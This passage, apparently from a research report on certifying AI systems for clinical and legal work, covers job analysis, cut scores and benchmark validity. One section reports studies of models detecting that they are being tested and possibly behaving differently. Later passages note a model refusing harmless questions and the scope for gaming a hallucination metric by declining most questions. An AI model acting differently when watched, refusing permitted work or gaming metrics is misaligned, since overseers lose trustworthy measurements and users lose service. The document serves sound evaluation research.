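Copying has advantages as well. Once someone discovers the blind spot, the developer can correct it in every copy, while a health system would have to find and retrain its 20 doctors one by one. It also makes sense to spend far more on testing one AI system than one doctor, because the result applies to every copy.

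### What counts as the candidate

The candidate for a certificate includes more than the model. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note that a model is often part of a larger system, where other software may choose which data it receives and let it use tools. Its performance can also depend on how its instructions are worded and on earlier cases that remain in its working memory. The developer may update the model during the evaluation, so McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version.

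On the Spanish exams, changing the instructions made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4% with a neutral prompt and 91.8% when prompted for an expert's answer. But a multiple-choice question includes all the information needed to answer it, while in real work some of that information is often missing. For example, a model that can identify an interaction between two drugs will miss it if the software fails to retrieve one of them from the patient's medication list.

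A doctor who moves to another hospital keeps the same knowledge and habits, but an AI system given new instructions or a new source of records may behave differently in every case from then on. The certificate should therefore name the model's version, instructions, tools, data sources and settings, and a change to any of them may require a new test.

### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone achieves with full effort under observation, from typical performance, which is what the same person does on an ordinary day. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) links this distinction in job performance to a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. Exams and most work samples measure maximum performance, because candidates know that someone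 is assessing them and only need to keep up the effort for a few hours.

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only .42 between typical and maximum performance. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. An ability test is therefore better at predicting what workers can do than what they will do when nobody is checking.

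AI systems do not get bored or tired, which removes some of the usual reasons for the gap. A gap would still arise if a system recognised tests and behaved differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test record was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so the study does not show how often models consider, while working, whether they are being tested.

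There is less evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave better because it expects a check, underperform deliberately, or act carelessly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. However, the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not find that suspicion systematically influenced the outcome. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct response, but it still carried out the instruction.

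*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. More realistic tests seem to help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of how readily GPT-5.2 recognised a test. In simulations of ordinary use, all three were within 2.6 times their level in real use, while traditional handcrafted tests produced much higher levels. This gives certifiers a reason to build tests from ordinary case files, including their clutter and missing pages.

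### Where AI is easier to test

A certifier can test an AI system in ways that would be impossible with a person. Sühr and colleagues mention that the system can start each test with no memory of the last one, and that a test can be far longer than a person could bear. The certifier can also submit the same patient file twice, changing only the patient's age, and see whether the decision changes.

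Longer tests give more precise results. If a system gets 95% of 200 cases right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 5,000 cases it is about 0.6 points. The 5,000 cases have to be different, because running the same 200 cases 25 times mainly shows how consistent the system is. Two systems can also take the same cases, so that neither looks better because it had easier ones. Marking is the expensive part, since experts still have to judge any answer that has no simple key.

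If abilities rise together in AI systems as they do in people, a high exam score is some evidence that a system has other abilities too. That would support using exams despite the differences between people and models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in their scores. The pattern looks even stronger in AI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that put the figure at about 66%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

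But these studies mix old, weak models with new, strong ones. A group of people aged five to forty would also show a large general factor, because the adults would beat the children at almost everything. A certifier usually has to judge current models, which differ much less. When Krakauer looked only at models released since September 2024, the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from a peak of 92% to 64%. However, only four models had the necessary scores, too few to be sure of the change. Models also learn from overlapping data, and developers train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common factor may simply reflect how much computing power went into training.

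The bigger gap for certification is that all these correlations are between benchmarks, so they do not show that the general factor extends to a job. Of the two models that Alaa and colleagues compared, the one that did better on exam questions did worse on hospital notes.

### Which lessons carry over

The validity coefficients from hiring research do not apply to AI systems, even as rough estimates, and neither do the cut scores of human exams. Both depend on how knowledge, judgement and habits are correlated in people.

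Checking a test against a criterion also applies to AI systems. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people, then observed how the same models behaved in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse, which the questionnaires alone could not have revealed.

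The advice to sample the work also applies to AI, and the case for it is stronger than with people. Among people, exams predict performance about as well as work samples do, partly because someone who has the knowledge usually has the other abilities too. If an AI system lacks that link between knowledge and other abilities, an exam loses much of its value as evidence. A work sample loses less, because the certifier judges the work itself. A pharmacist can tell whether a prescription renewal was safe without a theory of what kind of mind, if any, made the decision. The certifier still has to assume that the sampled cases resemble the real ones and that the system will behave the same way outside the test.

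Supervisors often disagree about how good a worker is, and lawyers who mark an AI system's draft claims will disagree for many of the same reasons. A certifier therefore needs several independent markers and a record of how often they agree.

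## Defining the job, the comparison and the passing standard

Markers can agree on whether a decision was right only if they share a definition of the job and of a mistake. Employers and licensing boards get that definition from a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in a job do and what they need in order to do it. *Job Analysis for KSAOs, Predictor Measures, and Performance Outcomes* describes it as the foundation of both the test and the criterion, which is the measure of job performance. A task that the analysts overlook is therefore likely to be missing from both the test and the performance measure that might have revealed the gap.

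Two American guides are the usual authorities. Associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which includes guidance on licensing exams. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* covers hiring, and its 2018 edition follows the *Standards* closely enough that a certifier can use both.

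### From a list of tasks to the limits of the job

A job analysis often begins with a task inventory. Experienced practitioners list what people in the job do, and a representative sample of the profession rates each task, for example for frequency and importance. Margolis and colleagues advise asking about both explicitly. For a certificate meant to protect the public, importance mostly means the harm a mistake could cause. Multiplying the two ratings into one score can hide that harm. On five-point scales, a trivial task that comes up all day (5 × 1) and a rare task in which a mistake can kill (1 × 5) both score 5, so they would get the same share of the exam.

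The analysts then identify the knowledge and skills each task requires. A list of separate actions can miss the reasoning that connects them, so some analysts start from the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings they work in. In medicine, they might draw a grid with wards, emergency departments and clinics along one side and abilities such as medical knowledge and communication along the other.

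For AI systems, the list should also include the basic skills that examiners take for granted in people, such as noticing that two documents name different patients. The panel should therefore include people who know how AI systems fail, and it should add to the list any basic step that could hurt someone if the system skipped it.

The last step is to write down the limits of the job, including when the system should hand a case to a person. An American medical licence covers all of medicine, and doctors have to judge which cases are beyond them. A certifier should not assume that an AI system has that judgement, so the certifier needs explicit rules for handing cases over and a test of whether the system follows them. The certificate's title also has to match the limits of the job. Margolis and colleagues describe the confusion that arises if a cancer specialist is tested only on breast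 cancer but receives a certificate in general oncology.

The limits also depend on which tasks someone else will do. In a 2014 case, a court ruled that a chiropractic college had to provide a visually impaired student with a sighted assistant to read X-rays. Margolis and colleagues consider this reasonable if chiropractors can delegate that task in practice; otherwise, the court was redefining the profession. Similarly, an AI system that receives a medication list checked by a pharmacist has an easier job than one that must compile the list itself, so the two need different certificates.

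### Two invented examples

Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to renew repeat prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. It receives 40,000 requests a year and will accept at most 1 serious error per 1,000 requests, or 40 a year. The clinic and all its figures are invented. Its task table might look like this:

| Task | Requests per 1,000 | Worst likely result of a mistake | What the task requires | Hand over if |
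|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the request to the patient and prescription | 1,000 | Patient gets someone else's medicine | Comparing names, birth dates and doses | Records conflict |
| Check that the medicine and dose are within the permitted list | 1,000 | Overdose or misuse | Applying the clinic's rules | Medicine is not listed or patient wants a new dose |
| Check for allergies and interactions | 1,000 | Fatal reaction or bleeding | Drug knowledge and a complete medication list | List is incomplete or a serious risk appears |
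| Check blood tests | 300 | Organ damage | Knowing which medicines need tests and reading the results | Test is overdue or abnormal |
| Read the patient's message | 150 | Missed emergency or harm in pregnancy | Understanding everyday descriptions of symptoms | Patient reports a new symptom or pregnancy |
| Renew, refuse or hand over, and record why | 1,000 | Patient runs out of a medicine that is dangerous to stop | Weighing all the findings | Any earlier check is unresolved |

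Suppose that about 100 of every 1,000 requests need a person. The clinic defines a serious error as a wrong decision that could foreseeably cause death, a hospital stay or lasting injury, even if no harm occurs. This includes wrongly refusing to renew a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly, such as one for epilepsy. If only wrongful renewals counted, a system could get a perfect safety record by refusing every request.

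An invented law firm that wants an AI system to draft small debt claims could use a shorter table, because nearly every claim involves the same tasks:

| Task | Worst likely result of a mistake | Hand over if |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the debtor | Claim against the wrong person | Names or addresses conflict, or the debtor is bankrupt or dead |
| Check the deadline for claiming | Client loses the right to sue | The date is close or unclear |
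| Calculate the debt and interest | Inflated claim | Payments are missing or disputed |
| State the facts and cite the evidence | Invented evidence reaches a court | The documents do not support a necessary fact |

The firm might count all four results in the middle column as serious errors. A clumsy sentence would be an ordinary mistake, because the lawyer who signs the claim can fix it in a minute.

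### Choosing the criterion

A poor criterion makes every later step unreliable. If the clinic asks its doctors to rate each AI system they try, they will probably favour systems that seldom interrupt them, because they notice every interruption but few of the errors. A system that hands over 4% of requests and makes 3 serious errors per 1,000 might then get better ratings than one that hands over 12% and makes 0.5 per 1,000. The certifier would go on to keep the exam questions that best predict the ratings and set the cut score to match the best-rated systems, so the exam would favour the more dangerous system even if every calculation were correct.

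More ratings would not solve this, because averaging removes random disagreement but leaves a preference that all the doctors share. The usual correction for unreliable ratings would raise the exam's validity coefficient, making a test of the wrong thing look more accurate.

The choice of criterion has also shaped the argument over bar exams. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) found no relationship between the cut score and the number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions against lawyers. In a simulation with real candidates' scores, a lower cut score admitted more lawyers from ethnic minorities. If discipline is a good measure of public protection, California's high cut score excluded people for no benefit. But discipline is as crude a measure here as in Rozema's study of the bar exam, and a study of the quality of lawyers' advice might have found a different result.

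The clinic would do better to have two independent pharmacists check a random sample of decisions against the full record, without knowing who or what made them. The pharmacists would count serious errors and ordinary mistakes separately. This costs more than asking the doctors, and it misses anything not in the record, such as a medicine the patient bought elsewhere. Checking later hospital admissions would catch some of those cases.

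### Which people to compare the system with

Licensing bodies usually compare candidates with a minimally competent practitioner. According to CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, the sole purpose of a licensing exam is to identify people who can do the job safely and competently, not to select the "top" candidates. The California Department of Consumer Affairs defines minimal competence by having panels of practitioners describe work behaviours that distinguish highly effective, minimally competent and ineffective candidates. The panels should always include newly licensed practitioners.

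Other reasonable comparisons for an AI system can reverse the verdict. Suppose the system makes 0.8 serious errors per 1,000 renewals, or 32 a year at the clinic. The figures for people in this table are also invented.

| Comparison | Serious errors per 1,000 | Errors a year | Is the AI system at least as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pharmacist | 0.5 | 20 | No |
| Minimally competent pharmacist | 1.0 | 40 | Yes |
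| The clinic's doctors, renewing between appointments | 2.0 | 80 | Yes |
| A doctor checking each of the AI system's decisions | 0.4 | 16 | No |

The developer would naturally cite the hurried doctors, and a pharmacists' association would cite the median pharmacist. Both could be right about the facts.

The clinic has good reason to compare the system with its current doctors. Patients who wait weeks for a renewal may run out of medicine, and a better pharmacist does not help them if the clinic cannot hire one. A certifier has less reason to make that comparison, because other clinics with better staff will rely on the same certificate. Margolis and colleagues write that the *Standards* reject adjusting a credential's cut score to the state of the labour market, and they cite a 1989 finding that licensing bodies often lowered cut scores when professionals were in short supply. A shortage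 does not make a weaker system competent, though it may justify letting a clinic use one for a time.

The combined team is the right comparison when the choice is whether to remove the person. In the table, the doctor catches half of the AI system's serious errors, so removing the doctor would double them. If the doctor had grown used to approving everything and caught only one in ten, the team would make 0.72 serious errors per 1,000, and the check would hardly be worth the doctor's time. The certifier cannot infer the team's performance from how well each member works alone, so it has to measure the team.

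Minimal competence is a more lenient standard for AI systems than for people, because few people practise at the minimum. If nine in ten pharmacists make 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 renewals and the tenth makes 1.0, they average 0.55, or 22 errors in 40,000 renewals. An AI system that just met the minimum would make 40 if it took over all of that work. The clinic can defend its limit of 1 per 1,000 because its own doctors make twice as many errors. A body that certifies a system to replace most of a country's pharmacists in this task should require it to perform at least as well as their average.

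### Turning the standard into a cut score

A standard describes a level of performance, and a cut score, or passing score, is the mark on a particular test that represents it. *Standard Setting 101*, an article in the bar examiners' magazine *The Bar Examiner*, emphasises that people set passing scores rather than discover them. It suggests asking whether a passing score achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks.

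Licensing and certification bodies most often set the cut score, or passing score, with the Angoff method or a variant of it. Each judge on a panel of experts estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that judges who find this hard can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. Each judge's estimates add up to an expected score, and the average of these scores is the cut score.

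Here is an invented calculation for a five-question test of prescription renewals, with three judges:

| What the question tests | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that two documents name different patients | .98 | 1.00 | .96 | .98 |
| Finding a recorded allergy | .90 | .95 | .85 | .90 |
| Noticing an overdue blood test | .80 | .70 | .75 | .75 |
| Recognising a common drug interaction | .70 | .60 | .65 | .65 |
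| Recognising a rare drug interaction | .35 | .25 | .30 | .30 |
| Total | 3.73 | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.58 |

The cut score is 3.58, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass.

Even for human candidates, the cut score depends on the judges. Margolis and colleagues note that judges who qualified long ago may expect too much of a beginner. In a common variant, judges see each other's estimates and then revise their own. According to research cited in *Insights into the Angoff method*, discussion can increase agreement among judges without bringing their estimates closer to candidates' real results. Repeating the exercise with a second panel at least shows how much the cut score depends on the choice of judges.

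The method is more misleading when an AI system's errors fall on questions that people find easy. Suppose one candidate misses only the rare interaction and another misses only the mismatched names. Both score four out of five and pass. If answers to the questions are independent, the judges' averages imply that about 30% of barely competent people would miss only the rare interaction, while about 0.3% would miss only the mismatched names. The panel would therefore expect a candidate with four correct answers to be able to tell two patients apart. An AI system can get the same score without that ability, much as the chatbots in the chemistry study failed a picture question that nearly all the students answered correctly.

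Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, criticise the method for reasons unrelated to AI. They argue that judges should consider how important it is to get a question right, rather than how difficult it is for a subgroup of candidates. This suits AI systems better, because nobody has to imagine a barely competent one. It would also raise the requirement for the mismatched names to 100%. There is little evidence for the approach so far. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, describe their trial with 15 judges and two 100-question tests as the first direct comparison between this approach and an Angoff method.

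Judges can also set the cut score by evaluating whole performances. Kane, writing for bar examiners, recommends methods in which judges assess candidates against standards of practice, because these make it easiest to connect the cut score to what the work requires. Pharmacists could read the decisions of several AI systems on the same files, classify each system as acceptable or unacceptable, and look for the test score that best separates the two groups. With only a few systems, that score would be very uncertain.

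### Why serious errors need a separate limit

The five-question test uses compensatory scoring, in which strengths offset weaknesses. The alternative is to set separate minimums and require a candidate to meet all of them. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) explains that credentialing bodies commonly do this for the overall decision, so a high exam score does not make up for a missing degree or an unfinished apprenticeship. But if an exam has a single total score, a good answer to one question can still make up for a bad answer to another.

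Suppose the clinic can choose between two AI systems. System A decides 97% of requests correctly but makes 3 serious errors per 1,000 requests. System B decides 95% correctly and makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000. Over a year, A makes 1,200 mistakes, of which 120 are serious, and B makes 2,000, of which 20 are serious. A has the better average, but choosing it would mean 100 more serious errors a year, along with 900 fewer ordinary mistakes such as needless hand-overs.

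A defender of compensatory scoring can fairly reply that the score only needs better weights. B wins if a serious error counts for more than nine ordinary mistakes. Weights also make the trade-off explicit, whereas a fixed limit can pass a system with 0.99 errors per 1,000 and fail one with 1.01. But under any weights, a developer can make up for serious errors by improving something else. Needless hand-overs are common and probably easier to reduce than rare failures, so the developer has a reason to work on them first. Reducing them saves the clinic's staff time but does little for the patient who suffers a serious error.

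Separate minimums also make a good system more likely to fail. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of six independent minimums, it has only a 74% chance of meeting them all. Margolis and colleagues observe that failing a competent person harms the candidate, while passing an incompetent one harms society. With AI systems, both errors can harm patients, since a wrongly rejected system might have served them better than an overworked doctor. A certifier should therefore keep separate minimums for the few things that nothing else can make up for, and otherwise let strengths offset weaknesses.

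Besides its limit on serious errors, the clinic needs a limit on how many requests the system hands to a person. Otherwise, a system could pass by handing nearly everything to a doctor, which would be safe but useless. About 10% of requests do need a person, so the clinic might allow the system to hand over at most 15%.

### Results for each client group

A system can have a low overall error rate and still be dangerous for one group of people. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's 40,000 requests come from patients who write in a language other than English. The system makes 5 serious errors per 1,000 on those 4,000 requests and 0.5 per 1,000 on the other 36,000, which is 20 errors in the small group and 18 in the large one. The overall rate is 0.95 per 1,000, so the system meets the clinic's limit even though patients in the small group face ten times the risk of the others.

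The certifier should therefore report results for each group and apply the limit on serious errors to each. For prescription renewals, the groups might include people who write in other languages, pregnant patients, people with kidney disease and those who take many medicines. For debt claims, they might include sole traders with incomplete paperwork. The certifier has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who divides the cases in enough ways will find a group on which the system does badly by chance.

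A system can have a higher error rate for one group without treating that group unfairly. Margolis and colleagues note that men and women who specialize in cancer may score differently on some exam questions because they tend to treat different cancers. Similarly, a system may make more mistakes for patients with kidney disease because their prescriptions are more complicated, and pharmacists probably do too. Giving people the same cases would show whether the gap comes from the system or from the difficulty of the work, but the patients face the same risk either way. If the system's error rate for a group exceeds the limit, or if the certifier has too few cases to tell, the certificate should exclude that group and require the system to hand that group's requests to a person.

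## Testing with exams and benchmarks

Once a certifier has defined the job, an exam is usually the cheapest way to start testing, because it needs no patients, clients or workplace. An exam for the clinic that wants to automate prescription renewals could show within hours whether a system knows which drugs interact and which require regular blood tests.

### How an AI exam works

Exam builders decide what to cover, write or collect questions, and have experts agree on the answers. Faulty questions are common. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues started with 315 groups of closely related, simple questions for testing AI systems. They asked four people to answer one question from each group and dropped the 64 groups in which fewer than three succeeded. After checking the other 251 more closely, they dropped 115 more for faults such as ambiguous wording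 or a wrong answer in the key. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 31 had no clear data audit or expert review.

Software runs the exam by sending each question to the AI system and storing the reply. The certifier first has to choose settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, whether it may use tools, and how long it may reason before answering. These choices can greatly change the result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% at its highest reasoning effort and 35% at low effort on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, which requires correct answers to every version of a question on every attempt. Longer reasoning costs more, so a developer might take the exam at one setting and sell the system at another. The certifier should test the setting that customers will use.

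Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the key. For free text, experts usually write a rubric, a list of separate points that a good answer should contain, and another AI model often does the marking. McKinney and colleagues recommend using a marker from a different model family, since models can favour their own family's output, and having humans check a sample of the marks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, ran such a check on 1,296 marking decisions. Their AI marker agreed with the majority of three physicians slightly more often than a typical physician agreed with colleagues. However, long answers tend to score higher on rubrics because they have more chances to mention the right point. When the researchers told two models to write more, scores rose by about 6 points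 out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters.

### From the first passes to near-perfect scores

In early 2023, Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark, about 60%, on all three parts of the USMLE. Within months, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested its successor, GPT-4, which scored more than 20 points above the pass mark.

GPT-4 also passed the American bar exam, and its developer, OpenAI, reported a score at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that figure to a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. GPT-4's rank depended heavily on the comparison group. Martínez estimated that it would have been at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it would have been at about the 48th percentile overall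 and the 15th on the essays, the part of the exam that most resembles drafting a claim.

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) cite a score of 96% on MedQA, the benchmark of USMLE questions, for a model released in 2024. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, each of ten recent models correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines. A certifier can therefore expect a leading model to pass most tests of medical knowledge, and needs to know how well passing them predicts the model's performance at work.

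### Do exam scores predict clinical performance?

Kim and Yoon made the broadest attempt so far to answer this question. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies, covering 195 clinical tasks. For each task they could analyse, they calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by MedQA score and by performance on the task. The average correlation was .59, with larger evaluations counting for more. MedQA's average correlation was higher with other medical benchmarks (.81) and with general benchmarks (.87), which cover subjects such as mathematics and programming.

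The correlation also varied with the kind of task:

| What the models had to do | Correlation with MedQA ranking | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend treatment | .80 | 5 |
| Answer questions about clinical knowledge | .70 | 25 |
| Diagnose | .70 | 26 |
| Answer patients' questions | .52 | 7 |
| Manage a patient's care overall | .48 | 14 |
| Extract information from clinical text | .28 | 13 |

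The lowest figure is the most relevant to prescription renewals, because most of that job is finding the right facts in a record.

Even the average correlation of .59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical performance. Kim and Yoon describe their evaluations as measures of real-world clinical performance, but 66% of them were multiple-choice tests. Many used quizzes or questions in the style of specialists' board exams, and the largest group used written descriptions of patients. MedQA's correlation was .76 with the board-style tests and .54 with the patient descriptions. It seems to predict best when the criterion is another exam, a problem Robertson and Kandola warned about in research on work samples.

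Missing data add to the uncertainty. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from each model's other scores. When they tested the method by hiding some known scores, the estimates were off by about 2 points on average, which is small but can reverse the order of two similar models. Each task also had only 3.6 models to compare, on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, .5, −.5 or −1, and a random order produces .5 or more half the time.

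The models also differed widely in strength, ranging from small models from early 2023 to GPT-4o, and almost any test would rank those correctly. GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics problems, had a correlation of .54 with clinical performance, nearly as high as MedQA's .59. Better arithmetic does not make a model better at clinical work, so much of MedQA's correlation probably reflects strong models beating weak ones at most things. MedQA would be much less helpful to a certifier choosing between two leading models.

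The gap between the .59 and the .40 for job knowledge tests in people does not show that exams work better for AI. The human figure describes workers in the same kind of job, who differ far less than these models do. The two correlations also measure different things, since the human one usually relates test scores to supervisors' ratings of real work. Researchers corrected the human figure for unreliable ratings, but Kim and Yoon made no such correction.

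### Tests on real patient records

A more direct method is to test models on real records. Alaa and colleagues, whose comparison of GPT-4 and Llama 3 appeared earlier, did this with seven models. The rank correlation between the models' scores on exam questions and on hospital notes was about −.04, so the exam was useless for choosing among them, although an estimate from only seven models is very imprecise.

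Alaa and colleagues also tested whether a model that answered an exam question correctly was more likely to handle the ten matching notes correctly. GPT-4 was right on 29% of the notes that matched questions it had answered correctly, barely more than its 28% on all notes. They concluded that exam answers predict little, but their figures are more mixed. PMY MedLlama, a version of Llama adapted to medicine, was right on 45% of the notes where it had answered the exam question correctly. Since its overall accuracy was 36%, it must have been right on only about 9% of the rest. For some models, then, a wrong exam answer was a useful warning that the model would fail on the matching notes, even though a correct answer was weak evidence that it would succeed.

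The matching was crude, since two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. A law firm could run a better-controlled version on one narrow subject, such as the deadline for suing. It could pair exam questions about the deadline with closed files in which the deadline decided the case, and check whether systems that answer the questions correctly also find the date in the files.

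In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested far more models on a much wider range of work. They gave 95 models 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Many of the researchers work at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group. Its press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, contrasts a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8% on BRIDGE, as if one model had earned both. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exam questions and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE.

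The overall score averages different measures for different tasks, so neither figure means that a model got 44% of the work right. The best model scored 87.6 at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, but no model scored above 9.9 at assigning standard medical codes without examples. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the best overall score to 55.5, so part of the gap arose because the models gave answers in the wrong form, which a hospital could fix with better instructions. Wu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, and doctors might not score near 100 either.

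Med Evidence Bench, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, shows where newer models lose marks. The first of its three levels consists of the 319 guideline questions. The second has 852 short cases that state the clinical question and provide the necessary facts. The third has 365 real laboratory reports with little background, and the model has to work out what the problem is. The ten models scored 98 to almost 100 out of 100 on the guideline questions, 29 to 66 on the short cases and 18 to 45 on the laboratory reports.

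On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 77% of the available marks for noticing the relevant results, but only 16% for recommending what to do next. They also earned about 16% for identifying the rule that applied to the patient, but these marks required naming a source for the rule, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompt did not ask for sources. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose the marks. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a competent doctor would score.

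The models lost most of their marks for omissions and seldom made the dangerous errors on the researchers' list. How much an omission matters depends on the job. A doctor reading an AI system's advice can add a missing recommendation, but a system that renews prescriptions on its own and fails to ask for an overdue blood test has made a serious error.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model's training text may include the exam itself, which researchers call contamination. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well by recalling them, as a student could with a leaked exam paper. Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 49 did nothing about the problem. They suggest putting a distinctive string of characters in the exam files, so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training.

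A safer approach is to use questions that are newer than the model. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. Of the 38 models compared, 84% scored lower on cases from after their training data ended than on earlier cases.

Yan and colleagues see this as a sign of contamination, but the models' knowledge could also be outdated, since their training data cannot include medical guidelines published later. When the researchers supplied relevant reference material, the models recovered much of the loss, which fits outdated knowledge better than memorised answers. Either explanation gives a certifier reason to worry, because patients need current advice.

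Contamination does not always inflate scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes only some of the questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. Scores on the public questions should have been clearly higher if developers had trained their models on those questions. The comparison is informative only if the public questions were available during training. Keeping a certification exam's questions private and replacing them regularly is still sensible, because developers will have much more to gain from a pass than from a place in a public ranking.

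### Altered and repeated questions

Changing a detail in a familiar question can show whether a model answers the question as written. In Kelly and colleagues' study, about 8% of wrong answers either solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false statement in the question. An AI model classified the causes of the errors, so the percentage is approximate. Someone writing a medical exam could take a standard question about the best drug for an infection and add that the patient is allergic to that drug. If a system still picks the drug, it has a fault that the original question would not have revealed.

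Kelly and colleagues built their whole test around such changes. The final version has 136 groups of four questions, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. They asked 18 models every question six times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the usual measure, the share of single attempts that succeed. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

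The researchers estimate consistency on one question by asking how often four attempts, picked at random from the six, would all be correct. If c of n attempts succeeded, the chance that k of them all did is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that succeeds five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. Its chance of four successes is 5/15, or only 33%, because most selections of four include the failure.

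Small differences in the usual score can therefore become large ones on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91% to 98%) and 29 points behind on the strict measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions. Anyone who saw only the usual scores might have thought the two models were about equally dependable.

The strict scores also show how a model's errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have answered about 70% of them correctly 16 times in a row (.978¹⁶). It actually did so on 92%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few questions that it missed repeatedly. A certifier can more easily find such errors and exclude them from the permitted job. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure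 came from questions that a model missed every time, and the other half from answers that changed between attempts.

Individual people answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer a question more than once, so their study cannot show whether people are more consistent than the models. As in the chemistry study, the models had trouble with images. About 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, which people usually count correctly. A clinic whose records include scanned letters or photographs of medicine packets should test a model on those separately.

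### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An exam without a penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing. A system that does not know the answers to 100 four-option questions would get about 25 marks by guessing and none by admitting that it does not know. Training a system to do well on such exams will probably teach it to guess, which is a bad habit for a system that should hand unclear cases to a person.

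AA-Omniscience discourages guessing. Artificial Analysis adds marks for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines to answer. If each correct answer added one mark and each wrong answer subtracted one, the system that guesses on all 100 questions would lose about 50 marks. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. In one round of results, the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of the model Grok 4.20.

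The rate can distinguish between systems that get the same score on an ordinary exam. Suppose two systems each answer 270 of 300 questions correctly, for a score of 90%. If the first has a rate of 60%, it gives 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. If the second has a rate of 10%, it gives 3 wrong answers and declines 27, and a clinic would much rather have that system.

The rate is not enough on its own, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. In a later round, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little knowledge. A certifier should therefore set a minimum for correct answers as well as a maximum for wrong ones, much as the clinic limits both serious errors and hand-overs.

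### What a score of 95% can establish

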